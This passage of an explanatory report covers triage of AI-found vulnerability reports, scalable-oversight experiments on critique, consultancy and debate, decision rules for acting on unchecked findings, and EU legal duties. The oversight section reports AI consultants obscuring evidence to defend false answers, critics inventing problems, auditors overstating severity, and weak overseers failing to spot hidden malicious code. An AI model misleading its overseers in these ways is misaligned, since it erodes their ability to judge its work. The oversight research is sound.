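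A second model from another company is a useful addition if it is about as capable as the first, but a different brand name is weak evidence that the two models' errors are independent. A test on known flaws can also measure how much their errors overlap. If each model misses ten of 50 flaws and their errors are independent, they should have about two misses in common. Six in common would mean a correlation (r) of about 0.5. Most projects have too few known flaws for this test, so vendors who sell several models as a panel are in a better position to publish the correlation.

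## Whether critique and debate help a less expert person judge

Even after a second AI has checked a finding, a person usually has to decide whether to believe the result. Running a program can show whether it crashes, but not whether the crash breaks a promise the developers made to users. To judge that, people who cannot read the code have to rely on what the AIs have written. They may accept a false claim because it sounds right or dismiss a true one because they don't understand it, and professional programmers make both mistakes too.

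### Accepting what looks right

Automation bias can lead even trained programmers to accept a machine's output too readily, even when it is short. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by an AI. An assertion is a statement in the code about what should be true at a certain point, such as that a name is no longer than 64 bytes. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about as good as guessing. They felt similarly confident in both cases, so their confidence did not indicate which judgments were wrong.

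Plain-language explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers less accurate and more confident. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites research in which readers consistently preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity and structure, even when the explanations were wrong. It also warns that a model can turn a conventional tool's doubtful alarms into reports that look rigorous.

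Developers also misjudge the security of code they have just written. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do two tasks in Java. They had to set up an encrypted connection and let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub's Copilot and the other without it. On the Gmail task, which was harder, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But nobody's code was fully secure, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. For example, none of the encrypted connections checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker could have posed as the server. After each task, the developers rated whether they agreed that they had solved it securely,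 and they disagreed only 11 times in total.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them code with an AI model. The engineers placed similar trust in routine and security-critical code, and only two noticed a security flaw that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. Neither years of experience nor having learned the trade before AI tools became common reliably predicted who would notice a flaw, but 14 people are too few to rule out a difference.

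Asking the AI for a review takes little effort, but the review catches only some problems. When Mousavi and colleagues added a review request to the developers' saved Copilot sessions, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 insecure encryption settings but only 42% of the missing name checks. It missed several flaws in the Gmail task entirely. The version of Copilot they used is now old, and newer models would probably catch more.

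Both studies tested whether developers notice flaws that nobody has pointed out. Developers may do better with a vulnerability report, because it tells them where to look, but they may also dismiss it.

### Dismissing what is hard to understand

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, a 2010 article by the makers of Coverity, describes the opposite error. Coverity looks for bugs in code without running it, and its customers commonly labeled a report a false positive if they did not understand it. One programmer insisted that the C standard lets a program write one position past the end of a list, which it does not. Another thought it was fine to use memory after releasing it, as long as the program had not requested more memory in between.

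False alarms made this worse. Once more than about 30% of reports were false, people began to ignore the tool and to dismiss complicated true reports as well, which lowered their trust further. The first few reports mattered most. True reports that people did not understand could start the same cycle, so the company dropped some kinds of analysis whose results were too hard to explain, and for many years it did not report timing bugs like the Linux one that Bajaj and colleagues later found with AI help.

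Records from Linux support the company's account, though a company that sells a bug finder has some reason to blame its customers. Guo and Engler's *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* tracks 2,125 Coverity reports from 2006 and 2007, of which developers examined 61%. One developer admitted to skipping reports that "looked too hard to diagnose". For the two types of report with the most false positives, the share that developers examined fell from 72% after the first scan to around 40% after later ones.

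Curl's maintainers have kept reading AI reports even though most don't describe real vulnerabilities, but they are specialists, and people who find each report harder to understand may give up sooner. Those people need help telling true reports from false ones. If they were only told to be more skeptical, they would accept fewer false reports but also dismiss more true ones. If they were told to trust the AI more, they would accept more of both.

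### Three kinds of help with one disputed finding

Researchers who study scalable oversight have tested several ways for an AI to help a less expert judge. In critique, an AI lists the errors in a claim or a piece of work. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them.

Suppose an AI reports that the address-book program can copy a name past the end of its 64-byte block. The maintainer remembers that an earlier function rejects names with more than 64 letters, and suspects a false positive. But the finding is correct, because that function counts letters instead of bytes. The letter "é" takes two bytes in the most common way of storing text, so a name of 40 of them passes the check but needs 80 bytes.

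With critique, another AI would read the report and list its flaws. It might correctly object that the report ignores the earlier check, but that would strengthen the maintainer's mistaken suspicion. The critique would help the maintainer only if the critic also noticed that the check counts letters.

With consultancy, the maintainer would question a single AI. If it argued that the finding was false, the maintainer might ask whether every name goes through the earlier check. The AI could truthfully say yes and leave out the difference between letters and bytes. A maintainer who did not suspect a problem with accented letters would be unlikely to ask about them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person reviewing one model's answer is usually in this position. They cite earlier experiments in which many judges reached the wrong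 answer because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

In a debate, one AI would point to the earlier check, and its opponent would have a reason to look for a weakness in it. If the opponent mentioned the accented letters, the maintainer could create an entry with 40 of them and see what happens, without having to trust either AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

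That hope can fail even if neither AI intends to deceive. If both overlook the accented letters, the false answer may look well supported. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may reach the right answer by recognizing a pattern it cannot describe. Training it to win debates could then teach it to prefer whichever answer is easier to defend.

### What happened when people judged debates

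*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research.

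Each person first chose the statement that seemed right. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, people questioned a single copy that the researchers had told to defend either the true or the false statement. About half the people in each group began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. The researchers also had AI models judge the debates.

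| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The researchers' test found that the improvement among people who read a debate is unlikely to be chance, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. The group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some people could have improved just by guessing again. Random guessing would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the sample includes people who read a debate before discussing it with others. In this combined sample, 61.3% chose the true statement after reading.

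After a debate, people's confidence was a somewhat useful guide to whether their answers were right. They gave only 28% of their answers with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Combining several people's votes also helped. When the researchers pooled votes in small groups and gave confident judges more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with others did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after. A project with several volunteers might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to hold a meeting, though the study's participants were strangers judging general knowledge.

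Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma got much worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 still made fewer mistakes than the people did, but Gemma made more. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already. A newly discovered flaw would not be in a model's training data, so AI judges might gain more from debates about vulnerabilities than they did in this study.

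The experiment also put consultancy at a disadvantage, because the consultant defended the false statement about half of the time. An AI auditor would normally defend what it believes. In open consultancy, the AI chooses its own answer, and if it is usually right, a judge can do well simply by agreeing.

### Doing better than simple agreement

A person who cannot check an AI's answers can accept all of them. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person will be too, with no effort. Any method of oversight should at least make the person right more often than that.

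Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found it surprisingly hard to help less expert people judge answers. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each person guessed an answer and then questioned an older OpenAI model, which had given the right answer to three of the four questions beforehand. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Everyone knew the model was usually but not always right.

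The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's original answers would have scored 75%. The model was originally wrong in 192 cases, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Together with the 71%, this means that people accepted about 62% of the model's wrong original answers and rejected about 18% of its right ones.

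The effect of these error rates depends on how often an AI auditor is right. If 94 of 100 findings were valid, people who judged like this would reject about 17 real bugs and about two false ones. If only 11 of 100 were vulnerabilities, as in the batch that curl received, they would reject about 33 of the other 89 findings and two real vulnerabilities. These are not forecasts, because people would probably accept more findings from an auditor they knew to be highly accurate. But the more accurate an auditor is, the more likely it is that a non-expert who overrules it after reading its arguments will make the result worse.

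Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy overall. It did help when the model was wrong, and those are the cases a defender most needs to catch. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to judge a GPT-4 model's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question, or 16 hours in all. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model. This group got 73% of the questions right, and the group without the list got 74%. The model's answers were again right 75% of the time. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

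One likely cause is confirmation bias. Once people have seen an answer, they may look mainly for evidence that it is right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite evidence that making people think for themselves first reduces uncritical reliance on AI more than giving them explanations does. In Recchia and colleagues' studies, everyone gave an opinion before seeing the model's answer, and that was not enough. But most knew so little about the subjects that their initial opinions were not much better than guesses.

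A more capable AI may also be harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier research in which consultants argued for a wrong answer half of the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

The team also reexamined a more hopeful study from 2022, in which people and a model did better together than either did alone. They concluded that people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. This advantage should shrink as models learn more, but maintainers may keep some of it. A maintainer knows what the project promises its users and perhaps how they run the software, and Mythos got curl's promises wrong. People may therefore have more to add when judging whether a bug is a vulnerability than whether it exists.

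### Whether one critique is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to the problem of checking code, although its judges were all AI models. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and then defended its solution. In the debates, another copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, which had no critic.

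The table gives the change in the judge's score in percentage points. The score gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the instructions |
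| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs of models are too few to establish it firmly.

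Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairs that improved, further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. The method would therefore take maintainers little work, since they could ask one AI to criticize a report once and then read the report and the criticism.

But a person who cannot read code may be in the same position as the gpt-oss judge, with no way to use the critique except to believe it. Asking the critic for objections that the person can test would probably help. For example, the critic could suggest trying a name made of 40 accented letters, rather than saying only that the length check is inadequate.

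Experiments with people had already given some reason for optimism about critique. *FindTheFlaws* reports that in a 2022 study, AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries than they found alone. In a 2024 OpenAI study, described by Elasky and colleagues, AI critiques helped people find bugs in code that models had written, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because today's models write code with subtler flaws and are much better critics. Checking a summary against its source is also much easier than checking a claim about a large program.

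Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well weaker AIs can oversee stronger ones in four games. They assumed a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means the stronger player should win about ten games in 11. They also allowed a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate but only 10.0% when the overseer had to spot malicious behavior hidden in a program. Success rates fell further against stronger systems. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but the results are a reason not to assume that a method that works for factual questions will also work for code.

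### From experiments to real vulnerability reports

None of these debate experiments used real vulnerability reports or the maintainers who receive them. Research on real reports tends to record what maintainers did, without testing whether help would have improved their decisions. Liu and colleagues found that open-source bug reports involving AI tend to be more complete but are not necessarily more valid, so a maintainer who trusts a report because every section is filled in is relying on a weak signal. Maintainers also increasingly use AI to investigate code and recommend fixes, which is often a kind of consultancy. The study doesn't establish whether this helps them judge reports more accurately.

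Maintainers have some advantages over the people in the experiments, because they know their software and can often run a test when an argument suggests one. A maintainer who cannot follow part of the code may also resemble the judges in earlier debate experiments who could not see the text under discussion. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has tended to work better in those experiments, because the debaters can quote the passages that matter. A debater could quote the line that counts letters, and the maintainer could at least confirm that the line is in the program.

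In other ways, real reports are harder to judge. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiments chose between two short statements, one of which was always true. A vulnerability report may be right about the bug, wrong about who can trigger it and exaggerated about the harm, so a maintainer has to judge each part. The argument may also depend on several functions in different files. Splitting the argument into small steps doesn't necessarily help. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

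Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose letting the person choose which details to check, so that the AI cannot steer attention toward the ones that hold up. Suppose a report contains ten details that a non-expert can confirm, such as that a function exists or that the documentation makes a certain promise. If one detail is false, checking one at random exposes it 10% of the time, and checking three exposes it 30% of the time. The invented HTTP/3 report to curl would have failed once somebody looked for the function it named. But the method works only if a false report contains at least one detail that the person can recognize as false. A report can describe every line of code correctly and still be wrong about whether an attacker can reach that code. The researchers proved guarantees for the method under stated assumptions, but they tested it only with AI models in the role of the person.

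A debate would at least take maintainers little time to read. Six speeches of 100 words each take about three minutes, whereas reviewing a report can take hours. But if maintainers judged as accurately as the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments, they would be wrong about two times in five, which is far too often to dismiss a critical finding based on a debate alone.

A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could collect recent vulnerability reports that specialists have already judged, including rejected ones like those curl publishes. They could ask separate groups of maintainers from other projects to judge the reports without help, with one critique, or after a debate, and count how many real vulnerabilities each group dismisses and how many false ones it accepts. The reports would have to be newer than the models' training data, because a debater trained on the verdict would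 have an unfair advantage.

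## When to act on a finding that nobody has checked

Defenders can sometimes respond to a finding before they know whether it is true. People leave a building when the smoke alarm rings, even if they suspect burnt toast, because going outside is little trouble and staying in a real fire could kill them. They would want better evidence before tearing down a wall to look for the fire.

### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of ignoring

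Let p be the probability that a finding is a real vulnerability, L the average loss if it is real and the defender ignores it, and C the cost of acting. Ignoring the finding costs pL on average, so a defender should act without checking when

pL > C.

This means acting whenever p is greater than C/L, where p is the probability that a finding is a vulnerability and not just a bug. For the batch of findings that curl received, p would be 11%, not 91%.

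Suppose a small company runs the address-book program on its website, and an AI reports two flaws. One is in a label-printing feature that few customers use. The company can switch it off, at a cost of about $200 in complaints and support. The other is in the core code that reads every address book, and the only remedy is a $10,000 rewrite. The company thinks each finding has a 20% chance of being real, and that a real flaw has a 10% chance of leading to an attack within a year, which would do $200,000 of damage. L is therefore $20,000, and ignoring either finding costs $4,000 on average.

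The company could also pay an engineer $288 to spend four hours checking a finding. We assume for now that the engineer always gets the right answer.

| | Switch off label printing | Rewrite the core code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting (C) | $200 | $10,000 |
| Average cost of ignoring the finding (pL) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Acting pays if p is above | 1% | 50% |
| Best choice without a check | act | ignore |
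| Most that a check is worth | $160 | $2,000 |

The company should switch off label printing without checking the finding. A check would save the $200 only if the finding is false, so it is worth 80% of $200, or $160, which is less than the engineer's fee. Without a check, the company would do nothing about the core code. There is a 20% chance that a check would show the flaw is real, and rewriting the code would then cost $10,000 and prevent a $20,000 loss, for a net saving of $10,000. The check is therefore worth 20% of $10,000, or $2,000.

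A less reliable check is worth less, and it is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. In the test of 40 real web flaws described earlier, AI agents could demonstrate only 12. If the company's check also confirmed only 30% of real flaws, but never confirmed a false finding, a failed attempt would lower p only from 20% to about 15%. The company would still switch off label printing, so the check would be worth nothing there. For the core code, the same check would be worth about $600, still more than $288.

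The company doesn't need a precise estimate of p for the label-printing flaw, since switching the feature off is worthwhile whether p is 5% or 50%. It can also switch the feature back on if the finding turns out to be false, whereas it couldn't recover the money spent on a needless rewrite, and the new code may contain new flaws. A fix may fail, as AI-written patches often do. If the rewrite had only a 60% chance of removing the flaw, it would be worthwhile only if p were above 83%.

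### How likely an attack is and how soon it may come

The estimate of L depends heavily on the chance that someone exploits the flaw. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first became known in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the share was still about 1.4% in November, when the number published that year passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025.

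If the company used 1.4% instead of 10%, L would fall to $2,800. Ignoring a finding would cost $560 on average, so switching off label printing would still be worthwhile. The rewrite would not be worthwhile even if the company knew the flaw was real, and the company would have no reason to pay for a check.

But 1.4% is a poor estimate for many defenders. Of the 495 vulnerabilities, 148 were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation appeared, so attackers will probably exploit more of this year's vulnerabilities later. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. A third of the 495 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, so a company that runs one should assume a higher risk than the maintainer of a little-used image library. And the rate is low partly because people fix flaws, so it might rise if they ignored findings.

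Attackers do not seem unusually drawn to AI-found vulnerabilities so far. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 published ones, or 1.3%. Stenberg also observes that new findings tend to be less serious. The exploitation rate may be different for findings that are still private.

Attackers can run similar models, but Valsorda thinks they probably have the same triage problem as defenders. Attackers also make mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a group that used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in an administration tool. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but errors in carrying out the plan probably got in the way.

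Still, attackers have an important advantage in triage because they need only one flaw that works. They can drop any finding that looks doubtful, but a defender who does the same may leave a real hole open.

Attackers also have less sorting to do once somebody publishes a flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the company's view that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published descriptions than to discover new flaws. After an AI agent found a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust, one group was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more within seven. Valsorda argues that secrecy matters much less now that anyone can ask a model to find the same flaw, but the BeyondTrust case suggests that secrecy still gives defenders some time. VulnCheck's figures suggest the same, since only 23% of the exploited vulnerabilities showed signs of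 exploitation on or before the day of publication, although attacks on secret flaws are harder to notice.

A defender can often wait a few days for a check while a finding is private. If the $4,000 average loss in the example were spread evenly over the year, waiting a week would cost about $77. But if the flaw were public and attackers usually arrived within days, most of the loss could fall in the first week. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends patching in as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous, for example because attackers are already using it.

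In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, points out that an application may contain many open-source components, each of which needs its own patch and release, in sequence. The company at the end of this sequence may have to wait for several projects, so its only quick option may be a temporary measure, such as switching off a feature.

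### Choosing how much an auditor reports

An AI auditor can report only the flaws it is nearly sure of, or every flaw it suspects. Reporting more usually raises recall and lowers precision. OpenAI faced this tradeoff with a model that reviews code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that developers can shift the balance through the model's instructions, from reporting only critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible.

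OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall because people stop using tools that are slow or raise too many false alarms, as many of Coverity's customers did. Trębacz and colleagues want the model to report findings that score highly on

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Unlike the rule pL > C, this formula is for cases where a person checks every finding, and it includes the cost of that person's time. Suppose a check costs $36 and a false alarm causes another $20 of harm. A finding that would save $1,000 if correct is worth reporting when its probability is above about 5%, but one that would save $100 needs a probability of at least 47%. An auditor should therefore report serious suspicions at much lower confidence than minor ones. But AI auditors often overstate severity, so they would also report many minor suspicions at that lower confidence.

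The formula also considers each finding separately, but checking one leaves less time for the others. Suppose a strict setting produces 40 real flaws and 10 false ones, while a broad setting produces 70 real flaws and 280 false ones. A team with time to check 100 findings could check the whole strict list and find all 40 real flaws. If it checked 100 findings from the broad list in random order, it would find about 20, so it would fix about half as many flaws despite the broad setting's higher recall. This problem would be smaller if the auditor could put the findings that are most serious and most likely to be real first.

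Users of OpenAI's code reviewer seem to have found its balance acceptable. They changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of their reactions were positive. But a change doesn't prove that the comment was right, and neither figure shows how many flaws the reviewer left out. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. It uses automatic checks to try to catch as many mistakes as possible, and it accepts some false alarms because no developer has to read them. A defender with a good oracle could likewise ask an auditor for every suspicion and have a computer test each one first. If the only available check is an expensive specialist, the defender should probably ask for fewer findings.

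### What triage costs

Stenberg's example of a $315 scan that would cost $128,000 to triage comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. The $128,000 is an estimate that assumes an engineer who costs $72 an hour spends half an hour on each finding. Contrast sells a competing approach that monitors software as it runs, so it benefits if scanning looks expensive.

Half an hour per finding may not be too high an estimate. Elastic, a software company, says its senior engineers spend 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. If each finding took one to eight hours, as Aniszczyk and colleagues estimated, checking the scan's 3,560 findings would cost between about $256,000 and $2 million.

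If every real flaw were like the one in the core code, fixing each one would save $10,000 after paying for the rewrite. The review would then cover its $128,000 cost if it found 13 real flaws among the 3,560 findings.

Contrast Security estimated that a more careful scan with specialized agents would need much less triage but would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 including triage. The company also had a panel of three models vote on findings, but when engineers reviewed the findings that passed, half were false.

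On a smaller program, acting only on findings that all three scanners reported would have meant ignoring the two clearest real flaws, because the simplest scanner missed both. The scanners reported 59 different findings in total, and only three appeared in every scanner's report.

A random spot check is a cheaper way to estimate p for a whole batch. A specialist could review 60 of the 3,560 findings in about 30 hours, for $2,160. If 12 were real, the share in the whole batch would probably be between 10% and 30%. That range would be precise enough for decisions like the two in the example, because it is well above 1% and well below 50%.

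If none of the 60 sampled findings were real, the share of real ones among all the findings could still be as high as about 5%. That result wouldn't justify ignoring findings that are very easy to remedy. The sample also wouldn't show which of the other findings are real, and it could easily miss one disastrous flaw among thousands. Defenders might therefore also check every finding in the most exposed parts of the program.

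### Sending findings on without a review

Organizations that find flaws can leave the checking to the maintainer. By May 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unreviewed findings at their request, including 175 that Claude had rated high or critical in severity. But several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked the company to slow down.

By November, unreviewed reports had reached 3,225, and Anthropic warns on its dashboard that some may be false positives. At one hour each, checking them would take one person more than a year and a half. Most of the findings that outside firms had confirmed had still not reached maintainers, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity.

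Sending unreviewed findings makes sense when the maintainer can check them faster than an outside firm can, as Mozilla's engineers probably could. A volunteer who cannot check them benefits less, because they learn of possible flaws sooner but have to decide what to do about them with little evidence, before the deadline after which Anthropic may publish the details.

### Rules for accepting reports

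Maintainers can ask reporters to do more of the checking. Under CNCF's guidance, projects treat reports without a proof of concept as low priority. The proof has to attack the real program through its normal interfaces. CNCF has seen models copy part of a program, change it and then attack the copy. When a model does this, it may be a sign that the real program is safe.

It is better to give such reports low priority than to reject them, because many real flaws are hard to demonstrate and some models refuse to write exploits. A proof of concept that nobody has run is also weak evidence. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written ones are now common for widely publicized vulnerabilities. His team at VulnCheck rejects public repositories most often because they contain no exploit code.

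A maintainer can rule out many other reports by publishing a threat model. CNCF suggests giving the threat model and the report to an AI and asking which of the project's protections the flaw would break, if any. This takes little time and addresses the most common problem with recent reports to curl, which is that they described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. The maintainer has to write or at least approve the threat model, but can reuse it for many reports.

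Strict rules can also drive away people with real findings. *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) criticizes projects within GNOME, the Linux desktop project, for banning AI-written reports. Most vulnerability reports now come from AI, so such a ban keeps out nearly all of them. Some maintainers want people to rewrite the reports in their own words, but Catanzaro expects most reporters to give up or publish the flaw elsewhere. Publication is worse for the maintainer because attackers can read the report too.

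Maintainers also learn little about whether a finding is true from seeing it rewritten, because people can restate a false claim as easily as a true one. A working proof of concept is much better evidence, and an AI can often produce one with little extra effort from the reporter. So maintainers who want fewer reports would probably do better to ask for a test they can run than for a rewrite.

Projects can also pay someone else for the first round of triage. CNCF recommends platforms that run reward programs for bug reports, and asks companies that depend on open-source software to help pay for triage. Elastic uses one such platform, HackerOne, whose AI sorts incoming reports. Elastic's own system processes only the reports that pass, and a person makes the final decision on each. This saves money, but any real flaw that the platform's AI rejects never reaches Elastic's engineers.

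### Hardening the whole system

Some measures help regardless of which findings are true. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logins that require more than a password, and detailed logs, because these improve security even if a patch arrives late. Someone who runs software can do all of this without access to its code.

Suppose the address-book company has another 20 findings, each with an expected loss of $500 and a $2,000 fix. None is worth fixing by itself. But for $3,000 the company could run the program in isolation, so that an attacker who took it over could reach little else. If this halved the damage from all 20 flaws, it would save about $5,000. The saving might be smaller, because different flaws may let an attacker do the same damage, and adding up their losses would then count that damage more than once.

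Maintainers can also retire a component that keeps producing findings, or rewrite it in a language that prevents memory errors, as CNCF suggests. The proposal to delete old Linux network drivers is more drastic. Deleting code that nobody uses does little harm, and nobody then has to check the findings about it.

Even after hardening a program, defenders have to consider findings about the data or functions it must keep available. Isolating the address-book program, for example, would not stop an attacker from reading another customer's contacts if the program itself allowed it, since the attacker would never need to leave the program.

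### Who answers for an ignored finding

For years Valsorda taught new members of the Go security team that they owed reporters a prompt response and should be ashamed to ignore a report, because reporters offered rare knowledge and kept it secret while the team prepared a fix. In June 2026 he was writing that curl had gone too far by closing its vulnerability reporting channels for a month, when he found he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to spend time protecting users.

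A company may also have legal duties to its users. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Manufacturers must remedy vulnerabilities "without delay" and "in relation to the risks posed", according to the text reproduced in Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025). Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024) lists fines of up to €15 million for breaking these requirements.

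The Act does not require a patch for every vulnerability. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling* summarizes the European Commission's advice that a manufacturer must assess the risk and then choose a suitable remedy, which may be a patch, a change of settings or a warning to users. This resembles comparing pL with C, but a company that counts only its own losses may set L too low. If a flaw exposes customers' addresses, the customers suffer much of the harm, and the law is concerned with their risk too.

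Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty of the exploitation. An unchecked AI finding would not normally start these deadlines, because it is a claim about the code and not about an attack.

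A manufacturer that avoids certainty by never assessing its reports takes a risk, because its separate duty to handle vulnerabilities applies even without an attack. A draft standard presented by the European standards organizations CEN-CENELEC (2025) lists verification as its own step between receiving a report and fixing the flaw. Blaming a supplier may not remove the duty to report attacks. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, manufacturers must also report attacks on flaws in other people's components if attackers can exploit those flaws in the manufacturer's product. Those components could include a library maintained by an unpaid volunteer.

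Manufacturers also need their own records to show when they became aware of an exploited vulnerability, because the EU's reporting platform does not record this, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* points out. For a finding that it decides to leave unchecked, a company could note the date, its estimates of p and L, any temporary protection and when it will look again. This would not excuse a careless decision, but it would help show that the company had read the finding and chosen to postpone checking it. It is less clear how probable an unchecked finding must be before ignoring it breaks the law, and that may remain so until regulators or courts decide cases.
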